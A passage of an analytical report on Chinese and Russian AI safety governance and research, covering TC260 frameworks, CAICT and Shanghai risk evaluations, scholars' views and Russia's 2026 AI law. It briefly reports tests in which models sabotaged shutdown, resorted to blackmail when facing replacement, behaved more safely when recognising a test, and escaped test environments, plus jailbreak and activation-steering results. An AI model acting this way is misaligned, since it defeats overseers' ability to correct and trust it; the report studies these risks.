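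It is harder to establish which risks TC260 removed, because entries moved between categories as the classification grew. The official announcement, 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), mentions updates to the categories but lists no removed risks. Showing that a risk has lost importance requires tracing its entry through all three texts, since a missing heading may only mean that the entry moved.

TC260 includes a threat to technological sovereignty in the same document as technical and ethical dangers such as deceptive models. Among supply-chain risks, it lists unnamed countries' use of technology monopolies and export controls to cut others off from chips and software.

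### A risk that seemed unlikely soon

The frameworks list risks without ranking them, but CAICT's November 2025 report ranks some by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. It gives the highest priority to severe risks that are likely and already present in current systems. It ranks data leaks from chatbots in certain industries as medium because they are likely but less severe.

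CAICT recognised that highly capable AI could develop self-awareness or escape human control, and rated the potential harm as very high. It gave this risk medium-to-low priority because it considered the technology immature and the risk unlikely in the near future, but still recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation. *AI Safety in China* called it surprising that the report did not discuss chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, since CAICT's president had publicly stressed the importance of these risks.

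The ranking is logically consistent, but even a small chance of an enormous loss can deserve attention now, as Price argued about extinction. CAICT's estimate of likelihood also went out of date quickly. Less than a year later, TC260 cited models that had already broken into outside systems.

The institute's own evidence was also shifting. In January 2026, CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* ("AI safety governance research report") described tests in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged its own shutdown in 7 of 100 runs, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, facing replacement in a test scenario, resorted to blackmail in 84% of runs. It also cited research from Fudan University on models that behave more safely when they recognise a test. Most of its examples involved American models, so readers could still see loss of control as a problem for foreign companies.

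In February 2026, CAICT released a new version of its AI Safety Benchmark, first launched in 2024. The original tests covered content, resistance to attacks and safety in applications. The update added tests for "frontier safety", which includes self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. It also added tests for agents and for sectors such as energy and finance.

CAICT may list a risk as a test category without having published results for it. *AI Safety in China* reports that CAICT's published results in 2025 had covered only hallucinations (confident false statements) and coding models. Its first results for 2026 concerned agents on personal devices, and its testing plans for the first half of the year covered only part of the new framework. Companies also take part by choice; ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT invited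 them to register.

When CAICT does publish results, they can be unflattering to Chinese developers. Its 2025 evaluation covered 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI. It rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as "controllable". People without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of outputs could cause real harm without any changes. The models rejected fewer than 40% of sophisticated attempts to get round their safeguards. CAICT was already measuring this kind of misuse in detail while it treated loss of control as a distant concern.

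### Counting Chinese safety papers

Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) provides the most useful counts of technical research. It covers papers and preprints published between April 2023 and May 2024 with a substantial contribution from Chinese authors. It includes only work on frontier models, which it defines as large general-purpose models and AI models for scientific research. It excludes military AI and work that only protects AI systems from theft or intrusion, although the Chinese term for AI safety also covers such protection.

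They found an average of nearly 15 papers a month in the last six months, up from 6 a month in the seven months before, which implies roughly 130 papers in just over a year. Alignment was the most common topic. Work on explaining how frontier models function was rare, partly because many such studies use smaller models, which the count excluded.

The researchers also looked for groups that regularly worked on safety. They considered the last two or three authors on each paper, who usually guide the research, and listed every group in which one such person appeared on at least three papers. Eleven groups qualified, most of them at universities in Beijing and Shanghai.

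Individual papers show how closely the two traditions of testing can mix. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a large state-backed institute, produced one set of test questions on biological harm, cyberattacks and psychological manipulation, and another test that covered both ordinary harmlessness and Chinese values such as harmony. A group at Tianjin University tested models for self-awareness and power-seeking. A technical paper on "value alignment" from China may therefore concern human control, national values or both.

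Concordia AI published the 2026 edition of its report in July 2026. According to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026), Concordia AI counted 57 frontier safety papers in April 2026, compared with about 36 in June 2025. The April count is nearly 60% higher than the count ten months earlier and almost four times the monthly average of early 2024. However, single months vary more than six-month averages, and the figures cannot show that safety's share of Chinese AI papers has grown without the total number of those papers.

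The count depends even more on the definition. ETO's much broader count, which includes work on small models and general reliability, averages more than 1,000 Chinese articles a year from 2019 to 2024. Neither count covers the policy essays that Chinese scholars publish in Chinese.

### The Shanghai assessment

In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory published one of the most extensive Chinese studies of frontier risks, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. It assessed about 20 Chinese and foreign models in seven areas: cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, persuasion and manipulation, uncontrolled AI research by AI systems, deception, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems.

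For each area, the researchers considered where someone would deploy the model, who or what could cause the harm, and which abilities would make it possible. They then drew two lines. A model that crosses the "yellow line" shows an early warning sign and needs stronger safeguards and a restricted release. One that crosses the "red line" presents an unacceptable risk, and its developer should suspend work on it or withdraw it. Models below both lines are in the "green zone" and need only routine monitoring.

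No model crossed a red line, but the results varied widely between areas. The table shows six of the seven.

| Area | Result |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | All models in the green zone |
| Uncontrolled AI research | All models in the green zone |
| Self-replication | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Deception | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most models yellow |
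| Biological and chemical risks | Yellow zone not ruled out for most models |

The biological result matters most to anyone who relies on the content tests. The researchers said they could not show that most models were safe enough for routine release, and they called for more detailed work on how an attacker might use them. This suggests that a chatbot could meet every content rule while it remains unclear how useful it would be to a weapons maker.

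The study's categories closely resemble those of American and British evaluators, and its design shows that Chinese researchers take loss of control seriously enough to divide it into measurable parts. But the laboratory set the boundaries between zones itself, and different boundaries would have moved models from one zone to another. The study is also too old to describe current models.

Results on cyberattacks have become outdated fastest. Later in 2025, the Shanghai laboratory and two partners published PACEbench, which replaced simple hacking exercises with networks of several computers. The attacking model did not know in advance which machines were vulnerable, had to combine several weaknesses and faced real defensive software. The seven frontier models tested solved some simple tasks but did much worse in complex networks, and none got past the defences. PACEbench concluded that current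 models posed no significant real-world threat. By September 2026, Framework 3.0 was reporting that advanced models had repeatedly completed multi-step simulated attacks and broken through the limits of test environments.

Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* tracks newer models through a risk monitoring platform. In May 2026, Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating. In August, it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold.

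### Scholars who disagree

Chinese scholars disagree about how urgent these risks are. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences is among those most concerned about extinction. In 2023 he signed the Center for AI Safety's statement and told the UN Security Council that AI carries a risk of human extinction in both the near and the long term. In November 2025, he and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led a report by about 40 experts for the World Internet Conference, which CAC organises. The report warned of risks to human survival and proposed international procedures for suspending dangerous experiments and stopping model deployment.

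Xue Lan, a public policy scholar at Tsinghua University and an adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet, is more concerned with how institutions can keep up with AI. He co-authored a 2024 article in *Science* calling on governments to prepare for extreme AI risks. He also chaired the national expert committee whose 2019 principles included "agile governance", the idea that regulators should adjust rules as a technology develops instead of trying to settle them in advance. The phrase now appears in TC260's principles.

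Zheng Nanning, an engineer at Xi'an Jiaotong University, lectured the Communist Party's Politburo on AI in April 2025. In a 2017 paper on "hybrid-augmented intelligence", he and his co-authors argued that machines can never completely replace people, so engineers should build human judgement into AI systems to make them work better on uncertain problems. Zeng, by contrast, wants human control because AI could become dangerous without it. The two can agree on a rule that keeps a person in charge and still disagree about whether extinction is a realistic prospect.

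Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, wants safety to advance at the same pace as capabilities. He and his colleagues call this the "AI-45° Law", after the diagonal line on a chart of safety against capability. In March 2026, as chair of a new TC260 working group, he urged experts to anticipate frontier risks and countries to recognise one another's evaluation results.

Other prominent figures put development first or expect the most serious dangers to come much later. Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the Chinese security company 360, argued in 2023 that failing to develop AI would be the greatest threat to security. Wang Jian, who founded Alibaba Cloud, has argued that discussions of AI risk should include opportunities for development, though he also signed a declaration urging cooperation on safety. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua expected in December 2025 that truly autonomous general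 AI would take another 15 to 20 years, but he warned that the threat of weapons misuse had already risen from low to medium.

Lawyers are similarly divided. Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences rejects the idea that China can develop AI first and regulate it later. He proposes letting the State Council suspend particular high-risk technologies, under strict conditions to prevent abuse, and cites scientists' warnings about superintelligent systems. He also acknowledges that Chinese legal scholars disagree on whether the country needs a comprehensive AI law. Wen prefers a shifting balance, with stricter safeguards only where innovation turns out to be riskier.

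The government appears closer to Wen than to Zeng. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) finds that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable. Lee's *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the foreign ministry dismissed American AI leaders' calls to slow development as "fearmongering". This official position may affect how openly scholars support a slowdown.

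### The China AI Safety and Development Association

Several of the more concerned experts built an organisation to represent them, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which launched in February 2025 alongside the Paris AI summit. Its founders describe it as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes in Britain and other countries. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) trace its origins in *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, drawing on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents.

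A small group of Chinese scientists became concerned about advanced AI in the late 2010s. In 2023, invitations to the British summit at Bletchley Park and signatures on the extinction statement made the subject more respectable there. After the US and Britain set up AI safety institutes, well-connected Chinese experts designed a body that could talk to them. The leading figures include Xue Lan, the former deputy foreign minister Fu Ying, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour.

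CnAISDA is a network of existing institutions, not a new agency with its own laboratories and staff. This design spared the government from choosing one institution as the national leader. Its members include Tsinghua University, CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, and its listed address and telephone number are at Tsinghua. Singer and colleagues were surprised to find an industrial development centre from the industry ministry among the members, and suggest it may be there to balance the safety specialists.

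Unlike the British institute, CnAISDA showed few signs of testing models itself. Its main functions were to represent China abroad and advise the government. Its leaders credibly claimed government support, although the exact relationship was unclear. In July 2025, it organised the first plenary session on AI safety at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, the head of a major state-affiliated think tank warned there about weapons misuse. A foreign laboratory could use CnAISDA to find the right experts, but would need to approach a member institution to run a joint experiment.

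### Is the concern meant for foreigners?

Some observers suspect that Chinese experts and officials talk about catastrophic risk mainly to make China look like a responsible power. If so, most of the activity would take place at international events or in English, and it would impose few burdens at home.

Some of the evidence fits. Singer and colleagues believe the government backed CnAISDA mainly to gain a place in global discussions. TC260 publishes its frameworks in both Chinese and English, and the first was explicitly meant to implement a Chinese diplomatic initiative. The World Internet Conference report by Zeng and colleagues treated AI as a possible threat to human survival, but official summaries of the conference's main sessions barely mentioned AI.

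Chinese companies also publish little about safety. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released since 2021. The companies had published safety results that could be matched to the specific model for 31 of them, and for only nine of those by the time of release. They may have run private tests, and the figures include models from years when such disclosure was less common everywhere. Without the same count for American companies, the study can't show how unusual China's low transparency is.

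The evidence against the suspicion comes mostly from domestic work in Chinese. TC260 released the second and third frameworks at the opening of China's national cybersecurity week, an event for a Chinese audience. Sheehan and Singer note that China did not present the 2025 framework at the UN the following week, although it announced another AI initiative there. They conclude that the framework was primarily a guide for Chinese regulators, standards bodies and companies.

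The frameworks also lead to a great deal of routine work on further standards, which suggests they are more than a public relations exercise. Four months after the first version, TC260 published a plan of the technical standards needed to carry it out. In March 2026, it created the working group that Zhou Bowen chairs. Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026) reports that more than 350 people from over 200 organisations attended the group's meeting in May and discussed 16 proposed national standards. Mok's *Security Classification and Grading Methods for Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2026) describes the draft TC260 issued in July for sorting AI applications by risk.

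Scholars also write for Chinese readers about severe risks. Xiao Xi, a dean at Jilin University, published a long article in a Chinese journal on how AI models could help terrorists obtain dangerous biological material. In March 2026, Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy published *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* ("The misuse of AI by non-state actors and its impact on international security"), a collection of essays on terrorists and criminal groups. The essays grew out of talks with American and European partners, so international contact clearly influenced the subject, but scholars do not need to publish a report in Chinese to impress those partners.

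Chinese authorities responded quickly when an AI risk became a domestic concern in early 2026. Millions of people in China heard about OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can operate a user's computer, and many installed it. The industry ministry and the national computer emergency team warned about security holes and about hidden instructions that could make the agent leak data. The Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", named after the tool's nickname, and warned in it that the agent could spread misinformation. Posts about the manual passed a million views on one social network. Regulators began drafting standards within weeks.

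The domestic evidence is strong enough to reject the idea that Chinese concern about AI safety is mainly for foreign audiences, but it is weaker for catastrophic risks. The working group's announced priorities for 2026 were risk grading, companies' security capabilities, humanlike chatbots, agents, safeguards and data protection. Work on agents and safeguards could help prevent loss of control, but none of the six is devoted to loss of control or weapons misuse. An official from a CAC data centre said in 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) that China urgently needs regular professional testing to find contaminated training data and hidden backdoors and to measure the strength of safeguards.

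Catastrophic risk seems to be getting more attention within China. In September 2026, Concordia AI reported that CAC had drawn attention to loss of control and to the combination of AI and biology. It also described a staged release of Z.AI's GLM-5.3 model and, in October, Moonshot's decision to limit the hacking abilities of its Kimi model. Limiting a product's abilities has a commercial cost, so it is better evidence of concern than a speech. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, observes that China's AI industry is finding it harder to treat safety as a minor issue.

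### How much scholars influence regulators

Even sincere academic concern may have little effect on the rules. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, written after the second framework, argues that scholars debate AI governance intensely but much of the discussion has limited influence on policy. After issuing its rules on generative AI, CAC was in no hurry to issue more binding law and relied instead on TC260's annual updates.

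The history of the proposed AI law supports this view. The State Council announced plans for one in 2023, and two groups of legal scholars wrote model versions. Both groups expanded their proposals to cover extreme risks in early 2026. But the national legislature's later plans became vaguer, and it did not treat the law as urgent.

Singer and colleagues describe a more influential role for Chinese academics, who often bring technical ideas and foreign experience to officials. Some advise senior leaders directly, and Xue and Zheng both have this kind of access. But it is difficult to prove that a particular lecture or essay changed a policy, because the advice is usually private and officials may invite scholars who already agree with them.

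Academic influence is easier to see in technical standards. Zhou Bowen chairs the group that drafts national safety standards, while Zhou Hui's proposal for a power to suspend AI development has not gone beyond an essay. For foreign researchers, TC260's drafts are therefore a better guide than law journals to which academic ideas could soon affect Chinese companies.

Those standards may soon matter more. On 29 June 2026, a State Council meeting called for better systems for testing and certifying AI. Trivium China's *State Council signals AI safety testing regime* (2026) interprets this as preparation for checks before models are released. If the checks become compulsory, how much they help against catastrophic risk will depend on whether they test what a model could help someone do, or mainly whether its answers comply with the content rules.

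## Reading Russian research: sovereignty and information security

Russian scholars of politics, security and law mostly see AI risk as a matter of who controls the technology and the information it produces, so the common view that Russians worry about sovereignty is partly right. But Russian engineers study attacks on machine-learning systems, sociologists study inequality, and a few authors write about human extinction.

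Nobody appears to have published a count of AI risk topics in eLIBRARY, the main index of Russian research, so estimates of how common each topic is have to be qualitative. The closest substitute is *Технологии ИИ* ("AI technologies", Sufiyanova 2025), a review of Russian and foreign work from 2023 and 2024. Sufiyanova looked only for work on politics, so sovereignty and hostile influence dominate the review. Anyone attempting a count would also have to choose journals carefully, because eLIBRARY removed more than 300 from its citation index in 2017 for poor publishing standards.

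### What each discipline studies

In Russian international relations research, the main harm is dependence on other countries. Dresvyanin (2025), in *Модели управления искусственным интеллектом в условиях технологического суверенитета* ("Models of AI governance under technological sovereignty"), argues that EU regulators use risk assessment to protect fundamental rights, while Russian regulators use it to protect sovereignty and national security. Russian assessors therefore concentrate on foreign platforms, leaks of critical data and loss of control over technology. In the hospital hiring example, they would start with who built the model and where the hospital keeps the data, not with the gap between men and women.

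In *Artificial Intelligence Ethics as a Realm of International Discursive Competition*, Pomozova and Litvak (2025) treat AI ethics as a contest between states. They accept that Russia lags well behind the US, China and the EU, and call its ethical regulation of AI "unimpressive so far". But they believe Russia could lead countries with similar values in writing ethical standards. Their article shows that Russian journals do print criticism of Russian policy.

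Lawyers write about both state security and ordinary disputes over harm. Eresko (2024), in *Legal Support of the Security of the Information Space*, lists five risks: stolen passwords and secrets, loss of privacy, deepfakes, AI-assisted hacking of state systems, and unclear authorship. Eresko treats all five as threats to Russia's "information space", though most would be familiar to a European lawyer, and warns that distorted world news could serve as an information weapon.

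She is also more positive than Pomozova and Litvak about Russian regulation. She cites Stanford University's AI Index, which ranked Russia second among 25 countries for the number of AI laws passed from 2016 to 2021. Russia passed six and the United States 13. A year later, Russia had fallen to fifth. The ranking measures how often parliaments pass laws, so it does not contradict the view that Russian rules are weak.

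Yulia Kharitonova and two co-authors covered liability in a 2022 article in Perm University's law journal. Russian civil law already makes the owner of a "source of increased danger", such as a car, pay for harm even when the owner is not at fault. One question for lawyers is whether this rule should cover AI systems. The same three researchers had written about algorithmic bias a year earlier, so Russian researchers study discrimination as well as Western ones. *Shaping Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Model* (Buryaga, Djuzhoma and Artemenko, 2025), from HSE University in Moscow, compares Russian and foreign approaches to regulation.

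Some sociologists at HSE study deepfakes as a social threat, while others in Russia study broader social effects of AI. In 2021, Tatiana Martynenko and Daria Dobrinskaya of Moscow State University described a shift from a "digital divide" to an "algorithmic" one, in which people with equal access to the internet can differ in how well they understand algorithms and how much they benefit from them. In St Petersburg, Andrey Rezaev and Natalia Tregubova use the term "artificial sociality" for social life in which AI takes part.

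Engineers usually write about "trusted AI" (доверенный ИИ). In 2022, Dmitry Namiot, Eugene Ilyushin and Ivan Chizhov of Moscow State University published an overview of attacks on machine-learning systems, such as altering an input to fool a finished model or slipping false examples into its training data. Such work closely resembles Western research on robustness. The Institute for System Programming of the Russian Academy of Sciences is also concerned about foreign software, and has produced checked versions of TensorFlow and PyTorch, the American toolkits most developers use to build neural networks.

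In 2024, the same institute set up a consortium for research on AI *bezopasnost* with Russia's Academy of Cryptography and a national centre for digital cryptography. English-language texts may call it an "AI safety consortium", but its founders specialise in protecting systems from attackers, so a reader who expects a counterpart to the British institute will misunderstand it.

| Russian term | Literal meaning | What it usually covers |
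|---|---|---|
| технологический суверенитет | Technological sovereignty | Independence from foreign suppliers, and sometimes from foreign values in AI models |
| информационно-психологическая безопасность | Information-psychological security | Hostile influence on people's thoughts and feelings, including deepfakes |
| злонамеренное использование ИИ | Malicious use of AI | Misuse, with much more on propaganda and fraud than on biological weapons |
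| доверенный ИИ | Trusted AI | Resistance to attacks and checked software, rarely alignment |
| сильный ИИ | Strong AI | Artificial general intelligence, often without any discussion of risk |

Some Moscow engineers work on the same problems as Anglophone safety researchers. In *The Rogue Scalpel* (2025), Anton Korznikov and colleagues, several of them at the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (AIRI), changed the internal activity of language models as they ran. Even random changes could make a model comply with harmful requests it normally refused. The paper is in English, so a search of only Russian journals would miss it.

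### The case for a separate AI ecosystem

Konstantin Pantserev (2026), in *AI-technologies as a Basis for Ensuring Technological Sovereignty*, sets out a typical sovereignty argument in detail. Pantserev, a political scientist at St Petersburg State University, writes about the Eurasian Economic Union, which consists of Russia, Armenia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. His argument has five steps:

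1. **A few American companies lead the field.** By his figures, the US had 69 of the most notable AI models in 2025, China 35 and South Korea 8.
2. **Smaller countries build on American models.** Training a leading model from scratch can cost $100 million, while adapting an open one can cost a few hundred dollars. Developers in Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan therefore based their national-language systems on Meta's Llama.
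3. **These models spread Western values.** They learned from mostly Western texts, so they carry a Western view of the world into countries with different cultures.
4. **Dependence gives the US leverage.** It can refuse to share technology. If a country stores its data in American data centres, the US can also block access to influence its foreign policy.
5. **The union needs its own AI ecosystem.** Pantserev proposes an alliance of developers, a family of language models covering all the members' official languages, shared training data, a network of data centres and common laws.

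The evidence for leverage is the strongest part of the case, because Russian companies have already lost access to foreign services. After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, major Western technology companies left Russia. In April that year, the code-hosting site GitHub began blocking accounts belonging to Russian companies and developers, including those of Sberbank, Russia's largest bank.

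However, some foreign technologies create less dependence than others. GitHub can close an account, but Meta can't switch off a copy of Llama that runs on a server in Astana. If Meta stopped releasing new versions, the Kazakh system might fall behind, but it would keep working. A country could reduce this risk by keeping copies of several open models from different countries, which would be much cheaper than what Pantserev proposes.

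Pantserev assumes most of the third step. He infers from the origin of the training texts that American models change people's values. He would need to show that Llama still favours American values after Kazakh developers trained it on another 150 billion tokens (pieces of words) in Kazakh, Russian and Turkish, and that its answers change what users believe. Much of his support comes from criticism of Western power over technology in Africa, including Abeba Birhane's *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa*. His sources therefore overlap with those of Anglophone AI ethics, although he draws a conclusion about states, while Birhane is concerned with communities.

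Pantserev also measures Russia's position poorly. He estimates that Russian developers are about a year behind by comparing the release dates of the main Russian language models (2023) and Western ones (2022), which doesn't show how capable the models are now. He counts data centres (4,280 in the US and 183 in Russia) but says almost nothing about the chips inside them. A new data centre in Minsk would still depend on a foreign supplier if it ran on American or Chinese processors.

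The most serious gap in Pantserev's argument concerns the smaller members. He counts 15 data centres in Kazakhstan, three in Kyrgyzstan and two in Belarus, so Russia has about 90% of the four countries' total. A shared network could leave Kazakhstan as dependent on Moscow as it now is on American companies. Pantserev notes that Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan could instead join a Turkish-led project, and advises Russia to offer better terms. But he never explains why Russian leverage would be safer for them than American leverage. Mikhailovsky and Seredkina also object to treating Western values as universal.

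### Foreign influence as the central harm

Information-psychological security concerns the mental state of a whole society. Scholars in this field ask whether someone is using information to frighten, divide or mislead a population, and who benefits. Russia's 2016 information security doctrine warns that foreign intelligence services use such influence to destabilise other countries. In this framework, the harm is therefore instability, its likely source is abroad, and the state is responsible for preventing it.

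Suppose a fake video shows the head of a central bank announcing a freeze on withdrawals. A fraud investigator would look for people who lost money, and a data protection lawyer would ask about the use of the banker's face and voice. A scholar of psychological security would mainly ask whether the video caused a panic and whether a hostile group had planned it.

The best-known work in this field is *The Palgrave Handbook of Malicious Use of AI and Psychological Security* (2023), edited by Evgeny Pashentsev. Sufiyanova describes its three levels of threat. The first is deliberately distorted information about AI itself. The second is attacks on infrastructure, for example with drones or hacking tools, which can also spread fear. The third is the direct use of AI to manipulate public opinion.

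The first level can include warnings about AI. Pashentsev's example is scaring people with claims that AI is a total danger, which could slow a country's technological development. He also includes inflated promises that feed a stock market bubble. An honest paper on human extinction would not count, because the distortion has to be deliberate, but applying that test requires someone to judge the author's motives.

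Russian foreign ministry researchers have classified a 2019 speech by the financier George Soros as a first-level threat. In it, Soros called Xi Jinping the most dangerous enemy of open societies because of China's strength in AI. The speech could have been manipulation or sincere criticism, depending on what Soros believed and how China uses AI. Classifying it as a threat doesn't answer either question.

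Foreign influence is also a central concern in the West. Scholars there study many of the same techniques, usually as "disinformation", but often name Russia as the source. The EU's diplomatic service calls such activity "foreign information manipulation and interference". In 2024, OpenAI reported that it had stopped covert influence campaigns from Russia, China, Iran and Israel that used its models. In 2025, the American company NewsGuard found that leading chatbots often repeated false claims from a pro-Russian network of websites.

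The two literatures differ more in whether they investigate their own side. In 2022, researchers at Stanford and the company Graphika exposed a covert pro-American campaign on social media. The deepfake cases Sufiyanova discusses are from Asia and Africa, and she names US-China rivalry as a major cause of malicious use. Since March 2022, people in Russia have also faced up to 15 years in prison for spreading "false information" about the armed forces, which makes some Russian campaigns dangerous to study from inside the country. A joint project could avoid this problem by working on how to detect fake video, though probably not if it also tried to identify who made it.

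### Russia's AI Ethics Code

Russia's AI Alliance, a group of large companies that includes Sberbank and Yandex, wrote the AI Ethics Code with the economy ministry and the government's Analytical Center. The first organisations signed it at a forum in Moscow in October 2021. Several hundred companies, universities and other bodies, some of them foreign, have signed it since.

The code is voluntary and covers only civilian AI. Its signatories agree to respect human rights, avoid discrimination, keep people responsible for AI systems and tell users when they are dealing with a machine. A clause on self-improving AI encourages developers to share information about how general AI might arise and to prevent the dangers. It also places the use of such systems under state control. A mainstream Russian document therefore addressed loss of control more than a year before the American open letter calling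 for a pause.

Supporters see the code as a collaboration because companies and experts helped write it and signing is voluntary. A commission with members from business and research oversees how signatories apply it. Critics can reply that the state controls several leading participants. It owns just over half of Sberbank, and the alliance's founders also include the oil company Gazprom Neft and a state investment fund.

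In 2022, Gleb Papyshev and Masaru Yarime, who worked in Hong Kong, offered another explanation for Russia's reliance on ethics. They called it "regulatory gifting", in which a government shapes its rules to suit an industry it wants to promote. On this view, the main problem is that companies face too few obligations.

These explanations are compatible, because a company such as Sberbank is both a developer that wants light regulation and an instrument of state policy. Three Sberbank employees, Neznamov, Chache and Churilova, analyse Russian AI regulation in *What is “Regulatory Path” for Russia?* (2025), and Andrey Neznamov has also chaired the commission that oversees the code. Their article is valuable evidence of how insiders understand the rules, but it isn't enough to establish whether the code restrains the state.

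Police surveillance would be a better test of whether the code is independent of the state. In 2023, the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Russia had violated the rights of a peaceful protester whom Moscow police had traced with facial recognition. If the commission publicly criticised such a case, the claim of independence would be much more convincing.

### The national strategy and the 2026 law

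President Vladimir Putin approved Russia's AI strategy to 2030 in Decree 490 (2019). Its principles included technological sovereignty, safety and human rights, so the concern with sovereignty predates the sanctions of 2022. In February 2024 he amended the strategy to cover large AI models and set new targets, including raising public trust in AI from 55% in 2022 to at least 80% by 2030. Pomozova and Litvak quote a passage saying that rules and ethical norms should not slow down AI development.

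Putin created a presidential commission on AI in February 2026, according to Business Magazine's *Putin Signs Decree Establishing Commission on AI Technology Development* (2026). That July, he signed Russia's first dedicated AI law. Lawyers had some chance to influence the law. A presidential council on civil legislation had criticised the original draft, according to Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026) reports that the draft covered the entire AI market, but the final law focuses on large models.

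SL Legal's *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026) reports that the law applies to general-purpose models with more than one billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Models small enough to run on a phone can exceed this limit, so the law covers much more than the most powerful models that concern EU regulators.

Russia's framework law on AI regulation creates two privileged categories of model, "sovereign" and "national". Both must have a Russian developer, process data in Russia, and comply with Russian law and "traditional spiritual and moral values". Developers can use open foreign components in a national model but only domestic ones in a sovereign model, as the government newspaper explained in *Путин подписал рамочный закон о регулировании ИИ* (2026) ("Putin signed a framework law on AI regulation").

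The government may require certain sectors to use only these models. It planned to introduce them first in critical infrastructure, according to *Правительство предложило критерии национального и суверенного ИИ* (2026) ("The government proposed criteria for national and sovereign AI"). The first parts of the law took effect in September 2026, and most duties for developers start in March 2027. Until September 2032, organisations in the restricted sectors can keep other models they already use, provided the data stays in Russia.

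The "national" category is a concession to Russia's reliance on foreign models. bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026) reports that nearly all major Russian AI systems are based on them. Some are Chinese. Yandex started training one of its leading models from Alibaba's Qwen, as did the bank T-Bank. This complicates Pantserev's view that dependence on American companies is the main danger.

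Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026) reports that the law's explanatory note mentions the safety of individuals, society and the state. But SL Legal's summary of the law includes no duty to test models for deception, resistance to human control or help with weapons. According to the summary, the authorities have also not yet set specific penalties. Interfax quotes Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko as saying the aim was to give Russian AI "its own color" and encourage its use in critical fields.

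Much depends on rules that the government is still writing. The digital ministry prepared drafts with the IT industry and released them for public consultation in late November, according to *Минцифры определило требования к ИИ-моделям* (2026) ("The digital ministry set requirements for AI models"). *Минцифры разработало правила регулирования и развития ИИ в России* (2026) ("The digital ministry drew up rules for regulating and developing AI in Russia") explains that the drafts include the procedure for granting sovereign or national status. The ministry also named four fields in which it wants to require Russian models. The website SecurityLab remarked in *Российский ИИ по обязанности* (2026) ("Russian AI by obligation") that foreign AI is sometimes better.

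### Writers on existential risk

Alexey Turchin is the best-known Russian author on human extinction. His book *Структура глобальной катастрофы* ("The structure of the global catastrophe") appeared about 15 years ago, well before ChatGPT made AI risk a popular subject. He has also translated English-language work on the subject into Russian.

In *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, Turchin and the American engineer David Denkenberger sort possible disasters by how advanced the AI is. A limited system could cause a catastrophe before it can improve itself, for example by helping someone create a dangerous virus. A more capable one might escape from its developers while improving itself. A system that already controls the world could do harm because its goals are wrong or because its designers' idea of a good future was flawed. Turchin and Denkenberger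 conclude that no single safety measure would work at every stage.

This paper appeared in English in an international journal. The subject has also come up in Russian journals, though less prominently. In 2023, *Философия и общество* ("Philosophy and society") published a series by Leonid Grinin and two co-authors on the development of AI and the fears it raises. The title of one article asks whether AI is unknown territory or a controllable force. Pantserev cites that article, though for a forecast that language models will start to replace knowledge workers within 5 to 15 years. Neither he nor Eresko cites Turchin, but they write about different subjects from his, so this is only weak evidence that Russian scholars ignore him.

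Other authors mention loss of control without making it their main concern. Pomozova and Litvak write that AI turns against humanity "only in the most catastrophic speculations". But they discuss systems escaping human control, and argue that nobody can guarantee military AI will obey its commanders until researchers understand how it reaches decisions. Russian foreign ministry researchers warned in 2024 that AI might begin to act as an independent agent in the medium term, and that the fate of humanity was at stake. They still expected people to cause most of the danger in the near future.

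Official policy gives scholars little encouragement to argue for a slowdown. In 2023, Putin rejected calls for a moratorium and said he wanted Russia to be one of the best places in the world to develop AI. Someone looking for a Russian partner to work on loss of control would probably do better with technical researchers, such as those at AIRI, than with an institute of international relations.

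### What war and sanctions hide

Since 2022, Russian scholarship has become harder to find from abroad. Clarivate, which runs the Web of Science database, closed its Russian business that year and stopped considering new journals from Russia and Belarus. Russian institutions also lost access to Scopus, a similar database owned by the publisher Elsevier, but many Russian journals remained in both databases.

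A change inside Russia may have had more effect. In March 2022 the government suspended its requirement that publicly funded researchers publish in journals listed in these databases. Scholars then had more reason to publish at home in Russian rather than in foreign journals. A fall in their English-language papers on AI risk after 2022 could therefore reflect this shift rather than less concern about the risks.

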